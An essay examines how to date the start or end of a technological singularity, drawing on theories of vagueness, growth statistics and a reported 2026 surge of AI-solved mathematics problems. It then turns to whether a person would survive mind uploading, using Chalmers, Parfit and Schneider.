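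The paradox arises only when neighbouring members of a series hardly differ, but a word applies at one end and not at the other. Some accounts of the singularity avoid it by describing a sudden change. If a laboratory switched on Good's ultraintelligent machine, having built nothing close to it before, a single day would have made the difference. A sceptic who expects no singularity can accept the paradox's conclusion. The paradox is a problem for people who, like Altman, expect a smooth change that ends somewhere completely different.

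### Are we in it yet?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the most straightforward reply, that vague words have sharp limits nobody can discover. On this view, one particular day is the first day of the singularity, so it is false that a single day never makes the difference. The way people use the word fixes the date, but the pattern of use is too large and complicated for anyone to know. The question of whether the singularity has begun therefore always has a correct answer, but near the limit people could only get it right by luck.

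Williamson explains our ignorance by a margin for error. Suppose people can't tell a month's progress in AI from no progress. Then they can know that a given day is in the singularity only if days a month earlier were in it too, so nobody can know that it has begun for at least the first month. According to the encyclopedia, even defenders of this view grant that it is hard to believe, and it is especially hard to believe of "singularity", a word that a few thousand people use in conflicting ways. Oddly, if use fixes the limit, a change of use can also move it, so enough people repeating Altman's July statement might make the statement true without any change in the machines.

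Kit Fine replies that we have never settled exactly what a vague word means. We could make it precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. For instance, "nearly all intellectual work" might mean anything from 90 to 99 per cent of the kinds of intellectual work. If machines surpass the best people at 92 per cent, we are in the singularity if the threshold is 90 per cent but not if it is 95, so the statement that we are in it is not yet true or false.

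Fine's approach keeps much of ordinary logic. "Either we are in the singularity or we are not" is true because it is true however we sharpen the word. "The singularity has a first day" is true for the same reason, even though we cannot truly say of any particular day that it is the first. Many philosophers find this combination too strange to accept. A less well-known variant, which goes back to the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, counts a statement as true if it holds on at least one sharpening. Under this variant, Altman could be right in a borderline period both when he said that we were in the singularity and when he said that we were on the eve of it.

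Others replace true and false with degrees of truth. The table applies this idea, along with Williamson's and Fine's, to the sentence "machines surpass the best people at nearly all intellectual work". The degree of truth is assumed to rise evenly from 0 to 1 as the share of this work in which machines surpass the best people rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

| Share of work | Sharp but hidden limit | Every acceptable sharpening | Degree of truth |
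| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | False | False | 0 |
| 92% | True or false, but nobody can know which | Neither | 0.22 |
| 97% | True or false, but nobody can know which | Neither | 0.78 |
| 99.5% | True | True | 1 |

Degrees of truth explain the paradox neatly. If progress from 90 to 99 per cent takes 900 days, then each claim of the form "if today is not in the singularity, tomorrow isn't" is true to a degree of about 0.999, and these small shortfalls from full truth add up. However, nobody can say why 92 per cent should make "we are in the singularity" 0.22 true and not 0.3 true. Degrees also assume that we can put all cases in order, which may not be possible for a word with several dimensions. A world with 40 per cent economic growth and mediocre machines is not obviously more or less in the singularity than one with brilliant machines and a stagnant economy.

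A fourth group of philosophers thinks that the limit of a vague word moves with the context. In Delia Graff Fara's version, the limit depends on the speaker's interests and shifts so that it never falls between the two cases the speaker is comparing. An insurer checking whether last year's accident data are still useful and a historian choosing chapter titles could then draw the line in different places without disagreeing.

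Diana Raffman predicts that when people going through such a series step by step switch to the new word, they also become inclined to apply it to cases they have just passed. If she is right, people who declare that the singularity has come will tend to say that it started some time ago. Altman's announcement in 2025 that we were already "past the event horizon" had this form. Critics reply that this describes the psychology of speakers and doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong. But the psychology may be what matters in deciding how much weight to give a public announcement.

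### Borderline cases of borderline cases

If we stop looking for the first day of the singularity and instead divide history into three parts (clearly before it, borderline, and clearly in it), we have two lines that we can't draw instead of one. One day's progress never seems to make the difference between "clearly before" and "borderline" either, so the same argument shows that the borderline period never begins.

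The table has this flaw because it treats 90 per cent as the lowest acceptable meaning of "nearly all", although someone who accepts 90 would surely accept 89.9. Adding further categories, such as "borderline borderline", only adds more lines. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury concludes that vague words have no boundaries. He compares them to magnetic poles, which pull on things with varying strength, rather than to pigeonholes. If he is right, we can reasonably say that 2026 is closer to the singularity than 2016 was, but asking which side of the line it falls on is a mistake.

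### Drawing the line by decree

People who need an answer can still draw a line. Most countries let people vote at 18, although people mature gradually. Forecasting platforms also draw lines when they write the rules for a question. For the singularity, a platform might ask whether the World Bank's first published estimate of world output growth will be at least 30 per cent for any calendar year before 2041.

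Under that wording, growth of 29.9 per cent would not count. Specifying the first estimate matters because statisticians revise their figures, as they did for American growth in the third quarter of 2026. A careful author would also add a rule for what happens if the World Bank stops publishing estimates. Two people who otherwise disagree can then bet on the question and agree on who won.

The rules don't settle whether 30 per cent was the right number. Nordhaus used 20 per cent, so a year of 25 per cent growth would be a singularity by his threshold but not by Davidson's, even if the two agreed on all the facts. Stipulation can also move the vagueness into the wording of the rule. For example, a rule that takes effect when AI can "fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher" doesn't settle whether a system that needs help once a month qualifies.

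### Finding a break in the data

Someone with a long series of measurements can estimate a date instead of choosing one. Statisticians call a date at which the process behind the numbers changes a structural break. Suppose an economy grows by 2, 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6 and 5 per cent in eight successive years. A simple test for a break goes like this:

1. Assume no break. The average is 3.5 per cent, and the squared gaps between the yearly figures and this average add up to 22.
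2. Try every possible break date, with one average before it and another after it. A break after the fourth year gives averages of 2 and 5 per cent and cuts the total to 4. The next-best dates, a year either side, cut it only to 11.2.
3. Find out how often luck would do as well. If we shuffle the eight figures at random, some break date brings the total down to 4 in one order out of 35.

The last step has to consider every date, because a search through enough dates will find one that looks impressive by chance. One in 35 is fairly good evidence that something changed. But the shuffling assumes that each year is independent of the last, and booms and slumps usually last more than a year, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

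The test does not show that the change was sudden. If growth had risen smoothly from 1 per cent in the first year to 8 per cent in the eighth, the same procedure would still report a break after the fourth year, with the same one-in-35 result. To tell a jump from a slope, one also has to fit the slope. In the original example, a straight line leaves a total of 5.9, not much worse than the 4 for a break, so eight years of data can't distinguish the two. A break date therefore doesn't resolve the sorites paradox, because the procedure will return one even when no single day made a difference.

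### How long a change takes to show

Random variation delays the detection of a change in growth, and smaller changes take much longer to detect. Suppose an economy has a known trend of 2 per cent growth, with random yearly variation of about 2 percentage points. The standard error of average growth over n years is then 2/√n points. By a common convention, a change counts as visible when the average is at least two standard errors, or 4/√n points, from the old trend. A rise in growth from 2 to 3 per cent would therefore take 16 years to become visible.

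| New growth rate | Years until the change shows |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 64 |
| 3% | 16 |
| 4% | 4 |
| 30% | 1 |

Sixteen years is an optimistic estimate. Random variation can hide the change as easily as exaggerate it, so after 16 years there is only a 50 per cent chance that the average will have passed the line. For an 80 per cent chance, observers need about 33 years. They also rarely know the old trend exactly. If they estimate it from the previous 32 years, they need 32 years of later data for a 50 per cent chance. If they have only 16 earlier years, no amount of later data will be enough.

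A fast singularity, with growth of 30 per cent, would stand out in the first annual figures, but a slow one could be under way for decades before it showed up in the statistics.

### Dating the Industrial Revolution

Even the most studied acceleration in history, the start of economic growth, has no agreed date. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) lists the rival dates. The traditional one is around 1800. Revised figures for British output later moved much of the growth to before 1750. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson date the start of western Europe's divergence to around 1500, based on how many people lived in towns. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in Britain from 1270, when their data start. Kremer's population figures suggest that growth had already been happening, extremely slowly, for hundreds of thousands of years.

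Bouscasse and his co-authors study one part of the question, when English productivity began to rise. They infer productivity mainly from wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. When land is fixed, more workers mean less land for each, and wages fall. From the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s, before and after the Black Death struck England, they estimate that halving the population would raise wages by about 62 per cent if productivity stayed the same. They count any wage growth beyond what the change in population explains as a rise in productivity.

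Between 1300 and 1450, plagues cut the population in half and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. That suggests three centuries without progress. In the seventeenth century, the economy began to support more people at higher wages.

The economists then fixed one break at 1810, for the Industrial Revolution, and used their model to search for another between 1550 and 1800. The most likely decade was the 1600s. But the simplest version of the model gives only a 59 per cent chance that the break came before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it came before 1680. Even with six centuries of data, there is about one chance in four that it came at least 80 years after 1600. The search could not have returned 1500 or 1270, which lay outside its range. The evidence against those dates is a separate estimate that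 productivity growth averaged about zero before 1600, but that estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with Kremer's rate of 0.4 per cent a decade.

The size of the later speed-up depends on the model. The table gives average productivity growth per decade.

| Version of the model | From 1600 | From 1810 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and labour only | 4% | 19% |
| With capital and population growth added | 3% | 16% |
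| Also letting land become less important after 1760 | 2% | 5% |

The economists prefer the version in the last row. Coal-fired steam engines provided energy that had previously taken land to produce, which removed the economy's worst bottleneck. All three versions describe the same history, but in the first two this change appears as a burst of productivity. The third accounts for it separately, which shrinks the break in productivity until the ranges of uncertainty on either side, 1 to 4 per cent and 3 to 8 per cent, overlap.

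Earlier drafts of the paper dated the acceleration differently. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) puts growth at 4 per cent a decade until 1810, with a rapid acceleration after that. Another version of *When Did Growth Begin?* puts the acceleration around 1770. The 1600 date for the start of growth did not change in any revision, which is some reason to trust it more than the date of the acceleration.

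Nobody at the time could have noticed productivity growing at 2 per cent a decade. At that rate it takes 350 years to double, and someone who lived for 60 years would have seen it rise by about an eighth. Even during the classic period of industrialisation, the most obvious indicator fell. Real wages declined slightly between 1730 and 1800 because population growth outpaced the gains in productivity, so a labourer in 1800 who judged by his pay would have said that things were getting worse.

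### The singularity as something that already happened

Some people think the singularity has already happened. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued this in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), published on his website, Bactra. He finds all the usual signs of a singularity in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life changed profoundly and disorientingly, old limits of space and time disappeared, and people joined themselves to machines. Markets and bureaucracies, which he describes as vast inhuman systems for processing information, took over much of the world and kept expanding. In his view, the singularity "was over by the close of 1918".

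The responses were mostly friendly. The economist J. W. Mason wrote in *The Singularity Is Over* that Shalizi had it exactly right and that he himself had tried to write the same post. The economic historian Brad DeLong also agrees but splits the change into two stages, one from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns for later life. His end date is almost a century after Shalizi's. The economics blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things (2010) reports that Hanson goes further back and counts four past singularities: brains, hunting, farming and industry.

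One objection is that no singularity occurred in the nineteenth century by Good's criterion or Vinge's. Shalizi largely concedes this when he says that his markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The period comes closer to meeting a criterion of self-improvement, since machine tools helped to make better machine tools, but people designed all of them.

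I think the argument does succeed against definitions based on disorientation, failed extrapolation or the end of a familiar way of life, because Shalizi's century meets them. A definition that keeps the singularity in the future has to include the machines' intelligence or their role in building their successors. Many of the looser statements of 2026 included neither.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

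Mathematics in 2026 is the opposite case, a break so large that it is easy to date to within a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

This is far faster than an older estimate would predict. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, though it warned that the sample of conjectures people remember is probably biased. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 21 of 100 problems in 34 years, which fits djbinder's count for 1992 to 2025. In six months they would solve about a third of one problem, and the actual figure is more than 90 times as high. The chance of five solutions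 in one month, roughly the average for those six months, would be less than one in a hundred million at the older rate.

That last figure assumes that solutions arrive independently, but many came together on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. If one company's model had produced every solution, it might be fairer to count them as a single surprise. But Levent Alpöge of Anthropic resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November using that company's internal models, so at least two companies had systems that could help solve such problems.

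Observers were much less sure in the summer. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that mathematical discovery was probably accelerating but hard to benchmark. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some fields in under a year, but nobody knew how valuable the extra papers were. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, with 6 per cent crediting AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of that rise might reflect more disclosure rather than more use. By October the doubt had gone, so the delay between the first signs and near-certainty was a few months, compared with several centuries for English productivity.

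Even here, some problems are borderline cases of "solved". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63 per cent of its 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 solved problems, or about 335 if the special cases are included. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (ProofAtlas, 2026), a ranking by AI models, classes 238 of its problems as open and 243 as open with "subcases solved".

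The Riemann hypothesis went through a borderline stage. The hypothesis is that, of the points where a certain function equals zero, all those still in question lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. One of the October papers proved that none lie in the outer eighth on either side. Measured by the width of the strip, the problem was then a quarter solved, though number theorists probably would not have measured it that way. Six weeks later a complete proof removed any need to decide how much had been solved. Vagueness about when a change happened can disappear in practice once the change has gone far enough, even if philosophers never agree on how to describe the period in between.

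One field can have a break without others having one. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects their ideas to be useful eventually, once somebody understands them. The August survey of discovery found a similar gap in computer security, where the number of known software flaws had risen steeply but the number that attackers exploited had grown much more slowly.

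### How one would know it was over

If the singularity is a period, such as Hassabis's "era", it should have an end, and the same difficulties arise in locating it. One candidate is a return to steady growth. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* contrasts two readings of economic history. If history is a sequence of separate growth modes, as Hanson believes, each transition ends when the new growth rate becomes steady. But if growth has been accelerating continuously, there was never a steady rate to return to, so the criterion can't be applied.

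Steady growth can be fast. An economy whose growth rose from 3 to 40 per cent a year and stayed there would have left the singularity by this test, although its output would double about every two years. Observers would also need time to confirm that growth had settled. With the same yearly noise of 2 points, they would need six years of data to detect that the growth rate was still rising by one point a year, and 27 years to detect a rise of a tenth of a point a year. At 40 per cent, output would grow nearly 9,000-fold in those 27 years, before observers could tell whether the singularity had ended.

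A plateau is another possible end, and it seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "over" better. But it is difficult to tell a plateau in the thing itself from a plateau in the measurements. If problems on djbinder's list kept being solved at the rate of the past six months, the remaining 68 would last about 13 months. After that, the number solved each year would be zero, however capable the machines had become. A mathematician quoted on Simon Willison's weblog has the same worry about mathematics as a whole, since AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Replacing them requires someone to think of new questions worth asking.

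An apparent plateau can also turn out to be a pause. Shalizi's end date of 1918 looks premature by economic measures. On Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, world output grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1870 and 1913 and by nearly 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973. An economist in the 1930s could have had good reasons to think the acceleration was over.

The third candidate is the point at which people stop finding the pace strange. Mathematics has a record of how strange it felt at the start. Two days after the October release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began publishing short responses from mathematicians. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. If someone asked the same people every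 October and their astonishment faded, that would be some evidence that the singularity in mathematics was over for them.

A sense that the pace is normal would be weak evidence that a singularity had ended, because people get used to change even while it continues. Leech and colleagues recall that five years before the October release, AI systems struggled with simple word problems from primary school. An AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad for school students was headline news in 2025 and would surprise nobody now. Children born in 2026 will grow up with machines that prove theorems, and may find the pace normal even if it is ten times faster by then. By this test, any singularity would end within about a generation, because the people who remembered the old pace would have been replaced.

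It makes sense to use the same test for the start and end of a singularity. If economic growth marks the start and a loss of astonishment marks the end, the time between them doesn't show how long either condition lasted. But a single threshold can be crossed repeatedly. With a threshold of 30 per cent, annual growth of 31, 29 and 33 per cent in successive years would start the singularity, end it and start it again. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at another. A rule could likewise start the singularity when growth reaches 30 per cent and end it only after five years below 20. Some criteria don't allow such a rule. If the singularity is the point after which people can't change the outcome, it has no end, and if it is the arrival of superintelligence, it ends only if the superintelligent machines cease to exist.

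## Whether a person would survive the transition

Many people who look forward to a singularity expect to take part in it. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines, which The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes as a fusing of carbon-based and silicon-based intelligence. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that people who wanted to match machines would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually. They might replace the brain part by part, or scan it and run the result on a computer, and he calls both procedures uploading. Before agreeing to either, most people would want to know whether they would still exist afterwards.

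Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, imagines a customer who buys a retinal internet connection in 2025 and later adds circuits to expand working memory. By 2060, many small enhancements have turned the customer into a posthuman, and by 2600 the only real difference between the posthuman and a superintelligent AI is that the posthuman began as a human being. If the customer ceased to exist during this process, someone else received the benefits. Schneider warns that such enhancement may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide".

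### Being the same and being exactly alike

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit uses billiard balls to distinguish two kinds of identity. Two white balls are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. If he paints one red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball. Similarly, a woman whose character changes after an accident may be "no longer the same person" in the sense that matters to her friends, although she has not died.

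Survival in the ordinary sense requires numerical identity. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, even if nobody else noticed. An upload with all his memories might likewise be only a digital twin.

An upload would also have to be conscious. Chalmers argues that it could be by imagining that surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it, which seems incredible. If it faded, the person would at some stage have lost most of their experience but still sincerely report that nothing had changed. He concludes that the person would probably stay conscious throughout. Philosophers who think that only living tissue can be conscious disagree, and if they are right, nobody can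 survive as an upload. The arguments about identity assume that uploads can be conscious.

### Four accounts of survival

Eric Olson holds that a person is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, this view, called animalism, fits every real case in which we think that someone has lived or died. It also explains how an adult can once have been a foetus with no mental life. But most people find its account of brain transplants hard to accept. If surgeons moved Anna's brain into Ben's head, and the person who woke up remembered Anna's life, Olson's view implies that this person would be Ben with a new brain, and that Anna would be the body left with an empty skull.

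In the 1690s, John Locke tied identity to memory. Thomas Reid replied in 1785 with the story of a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer who remembers the flogging, and then a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines identity, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general. That is impossible, because if a = b and b = c, then a = c.

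Locke's successors avoid the contradiction by saying that the general is the boy because a chain of overlapping links connects them, even though no single memory reaches back that far. They also count beliefs, intentions and character traits as links, as long as the earlier mental state helps to cause the later one. They disagree about whether that causal connection has to run through a continuing brain or could run through a scanner. Animalists object that this account implies two thinkers wherever there seems to be one, the person and the organism, which share a brain and have the same thoughts, and neither could know which one it is.

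Kurzweil (2023), in *Who am I + What am I*, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules are always changing, but the pattern lasts for years. He exaggerates how much of the body is replaced, because the DNA in most neurons of the adult cortex is about as old as the person, but plenty of other material is replaced. Schneider calls the general view patternism and regards it as psychological continuity in the language of computing. On this view, the algorithm that your brain computes, including your memories, makes you the person you are, and the hardware doesn't matter.

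Parfit (1984) thinks the other three accounts are concerned with the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that a person consists of a body, experiences and the links between them, with no soul or separate self behind them. In his view, the links that matter, which he calls Relation R, are psychological and may have any cause, including a machine. Relation R and identity occur together in ordinary life, so we never have to ask which of them we care about.

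Some people live well after surgeons have removed half of their brain to treat epilepsy, so a person can survive with half a brain. Suppose surgeons transplant the left half of a patient's brain into a new body and destroy the right half. On a psychological view, the patient survives. If they transplant both halves into separate bodies, two people wake up, each with the patient's memories. They can't both be the patient, because they are two people and the patient was one. But it would be odd to say that the patient died only because the second transplant also succeeded. Parfit argues that the patient is neither of them but has lost nothing worth worrying about. The philosopher David Lewis tried to preserve identity by saying that two people had shared the patient's body until the operation.

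### Where the verdicts part

The table applies these accounts to four procedures. "Moderate enhancement" might be a chip that improves recall by a fifth.

| Procedure | Organism (Olson) | Psychological continuity | Pattern | Relation R (Parfit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate enhancement | Survives | Survives | Survives if the pattern changes little | Almost all remains |
| Neuron-by-neuron replacement | Survives if the body stays alive | Survives | Survives | Remains |
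| Destructive scan and copy | Dies | Survives, if a scan is an acceptable cause | Survives | Remains |
| Copy made while the original lives | Survives as the original | Disputed | Two people have the pattern | Holds to both |

If a person is a living organism, as animalists hold, the person might survive neuron-by-neuron replacement. If the artificial neurons sit inside the skull and keep the heart and lungs working, the result seems to be a living animal with an artificial brain, much as a patient might have an artificial heart. If the procedure moves all the processing to a computer and the body then dies, the person dies too. Someone who thinks a person is a living brain would expect the person to die at some stage in both versions.

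The hardest case for psychological theories is the copy made while the original lives. To handle brain division, many defenders of these theories say that a person survives only if exactly one later person is continuous with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if scanning is an acceptable cause of continuity, this rule implies that copying a person's brain state kills them, even if the scan does them no harm. Defenders can avoid this by saying that the person survives as whichever candidate is closest to the original, normally the one with the old body. But then whether the copy is the original person depends on whether the original was destroyed.

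In Parfit's version of this story, a machine on Earth scans him and another builds a replica on Mars. The scanner damages his heart, so he will soon die, while the replica will live for another forty years. In a later reply to critics, Parfit (1987) says it is fairly clear that the replica is not him, because their lives overlap. He thinks that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and that most people are mistaken in finding the replica little comfort.

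Philosophers' views on such cases depend heavily on their theories of identity. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers whether a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Among those who favoured a psychological view, 67 per cent said the traveller would survive and 22 per cent that the traveller would die. Among those who favoured a biological view, the figures were 12 and 70 per cent.

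Olson's disagreement with Parfit may matter less in practice than the table suggests. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Olson considers numerical identity irrelevant to questions such as responsibility and concern for one's own future. So he could say that a destructive scan would kill you but that you still had a selfish reason to care what happened to the copy.

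### Chalmers's case for gradual uploading, and his case against copying

Suppose that every month surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 100 months nothing biological is left of it. Chalmers argues as follows:

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
2. If so, the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.
3. Therefore the original Dave survives.

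The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity, the rule Reid used against Locke. To reject the first, one has to say that replacing 1 per cent of a brain can end a person's existence. If 1 per cent seems a lot, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time, and one then has to say that replacing a single neuron can do so. On that view, since neurons die in everyone's brain, people might often cease to exist without noticing.

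An opponent could say instead that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave slowly dies over the 100 months. Chalmers asks why we should believe that, when we don't believe that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us. He also offers a second route to the conclusion, for a Dave who stays awake throughout:

1. Replacing a neuron does not interrupt Dave's consciousness from one moment to the next.
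2. If nothing interrupts it from moment to moment, nothing interrupts it over the whole process.
3. If nothing interrupts it over the whole process, there is a single stream of consciousness.
4. If there is a single stream of consciousness, the original person survives.

This argument requires only that an unbroken stream of consciousness is enough for survival, not that it is necessary, so it does not imply that Dave would die under a general anaesthetic.

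Chalmers then speeds up the surgery. If Dave can survive it over years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is an instant replacement of the whole brain, so he seems to survive that too.

The argument for the opposite conclusion begins with a scan that leaves Dave unharmed. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave.

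1. When the original survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. Therefore a destructive scan kills Dave.

BioDave still has Dave's body and would expect to keep his house and his friends, which supports the first premise. The second premise is plausible because destroying one thing doesn't normally turn another thing into it.

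A destructive scan and an instant replacement both destroy the old brain and leave a working duplicate, so Chalmers can't conclude that a person dies in the first but survives the second. He thinks an optimist's best reply is that when a scan leaves the original intact, Dave survives as both the original (BioDave) and the upload (DigiDave), as in Parfit's brain division, although it is then unclear which of them owns Dave's house. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that gradual uploading preserves Dave's identity through a series of half-replaced brains, which instant replacement lacks. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive scan. He would happily choose gradual uploading if his only alternative were an increasingly slow biological life.

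### Whether the pattern is enough

Schneider uses the argument from copying against patternism. If scientists could copy your pattern to another planet while you stayed on Earth, the person there would plainly not be you. Who that person is can't depend on whether somebody else is alive on Earth, so they would not be you even if the scan had destroyed you. They have exactly your pattern, so having the same pattern is not enough to make someone the same person.

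Kurzweil largely agrees, which is surprising because Schneider treats him as a leading patternist. In an argument he had already published in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he imagines being told one morning that a copy of him is ready and his old body is no longer needed. He says that he "may beg to differ". He then reasons that gradual replacement must also be the end of him, since it too leaves a new Ray and no old one. But nature is already replacing his parts, which would mean that he is constantly giving way to someone very similar, a puzzle he leaves unresolved.

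A patternist can respond in two ways. One is to add a condition, such as an unbroken causal chain that leads to only one successor, but then the pattern alone no longer determines whether the person survives. The other is to accept that one person can exist in several places, as one novel exists in thousands of copies. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects of this kind. This view has a serious drawback. Burning one copy of a novel doesn't destroy the novel, so if you were like a novel, a murderer who shot you the day after a backup would have destroyed only a copy.

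Schneider also objects that patternists can't say which enhancements are safe. Erasing someone's childhood memories would remove much of the pattern, while repairing ageing cells would leave it intact. But it is unclear what a patternist should say about a new sense such as echolocation, or about deleting all memory of a bad relationship. Becoming superintelligent would probably involve many such intermediate changes. She suggests that a patternist might allow only changes that resemble the brain's natural development, but this would rule out most of the enhancements that transhumanists want.

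Her last argument seems weaker. She supposes that doctors replace 1 per cent of your neurons at each visit. The final brain consists of new matter, like the copy on the other planet, so she infers that it isn't yours. It is absurd to pick a percentage at which you stopped existing, and she takes this as proof that patternism is wrong. But unlike the copy, the final brain developed out of yours while yours was working, which is what defenders of gradual replacement think is important. The missing percentage is a problem for anyone who thinks you die along the way, but patternists don't need to find one because they think you survive the whole process.

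### Whether it helps to go slowly

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject the common belief that replacing neurons slowly preserves a person while scanning and copying does not. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom. They compare each with an imaginary procedure in which tiny devices sit beside all the neurons, learn what the neurons do, and take over when a switch is flipped.

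They first argue that scanning differs from this instant replacement only in distance. A scan may put the new brain across the room, while each device is about 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres from the neuron it replaces. Across 86 billion neurons, these distances add up to about 900 to 9,000 kilometres. It would be strange if a person could survive all those tiny moves but not a single move of a few metres, and no particular distance looks like a natural limit.

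Wiley and Koene argue that instant replacement of a brain differs from slow replacement only in speed. If slow replacement is safe and instant replacement is fatal, then either replacement becomes fatal at some critical speed, or intermediate speeds produce someone who is partly the old person and partly a new one. They find both ideas hard to make sense of when the finished brains are identical. They prefer the simpler theory, on which speed and distance make no difference, and conclude that people should trust both procedures or neither. They trust both, and say that a person whose original brain survives has branched into two.

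The weak point is the reliance on identical results. A forged banknote could match a real one atom for atom and still be a forgery because it came from the wrong press. Identity over time may depend on history in the same way, as it does for Chalmers and his twin. This doesn't show which histories preserve a person, but it means that examining the finished brain alone can't settle whether the person survived.

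In a slow replacement, unlike in a scan, new neurons work alongside old ones. The table shows how much of this overlap would remain at different speeds, again for 86 billion neurons.

| Time taken | Neurons replaced per second | Share of the brain replaced in a tenth of a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 years | 55 | 1 in 16 billion |
| 100 days | 10,000 | 1 in 86 million |
| 1 hour | 24 million | 1 in 36,000 |
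| 10 seconds | 8.6 billion | 1 in 100 |
| No time | | All of it |

A neuron can signal to its neighbours within a few thousandths of a second, so even in the one-hour version, each new neuron joins a brain that has hardly changed since the last round of signals. If neurons working together is what preserves a person, an hour is as safe as fifty years, and the danger begins when the whole procedure takes seconds or less. This limit is blurred but not arbitrary, so the pessimist can answer the charge that any critical speed would be mysterious. Wiley and Koene could still ask why working together should matter, since nobody could detect its absence afterwards.

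Parfit gives physical continuity a similar role. He compares a body whose matter slowly changes to a ship after fifty years of repairs have replaced all its wood. The ship remains physically continuous throughout, but a replica built after someone destroyed the ship would not be continuous with it. Parfit thinks this kind of continuity has only slight importance, though.

These comparisons leave the patient's mind unchanged. Enhancement would change it, which makes the difference between fifty years and an hour much greater. Suppose a treatment replaces 80 per cent of someone's memories, beliefs and character traits. Spread evenly over fifty years, it removes less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of what remains each day. Parfit counts the psychological links from one day to the next as strong if there are at least half as many as in most actual lives. The slow treatment passes this test every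 day, but the one-hour treatment fails it on the day it is given. A theory that requires an unbroken chain of strong links therefore implies that the patient survives the slow treatment but not the fast one.

In both cases, however, only 20 per cent of the original links connect the first day directly with the last. Someone who mainly wants their present projects and attachments to continue has no reason to expect a better end from the slow treatment. Its advantage is that more of the old self is still there in the years between, and the patient can decide to stop.

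### A slow change into someone else

Wiley and Koene deny that their argument is a version of the sorites paradox. Everyone agrees that the two ends of the series differ when the example is a heap of sand, but people dispute whether they differ in uploading. Parfit, however, constructed a series in which the two ends indisputably differ.

In Parfit's thought experiment, the Combined Spectrum, surgeons can perform any one of a long range of operations on him. In the first, they do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of thirty, and he wakes up with slightly different eyes, a few apparent memories of her life and a new enjoyment of acting. Each later operation replaces more cells. In the last, they destroy his whole body and build a replica of Garbo, and the replica is obviously not Parfit.

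The series has to change both body and mind. If the surgeons used exact duplicates of his own cells, one could say he survived every operation because his psychology never changed. If they altered his memories but kept his brain, one could say he survived because his brain did. Neither reason applies at the far end of the Combined Spectrum, so if survival is all or nothing, there must be an operation he survives and a neighbouring one, differing by only a few cells, that he does not.

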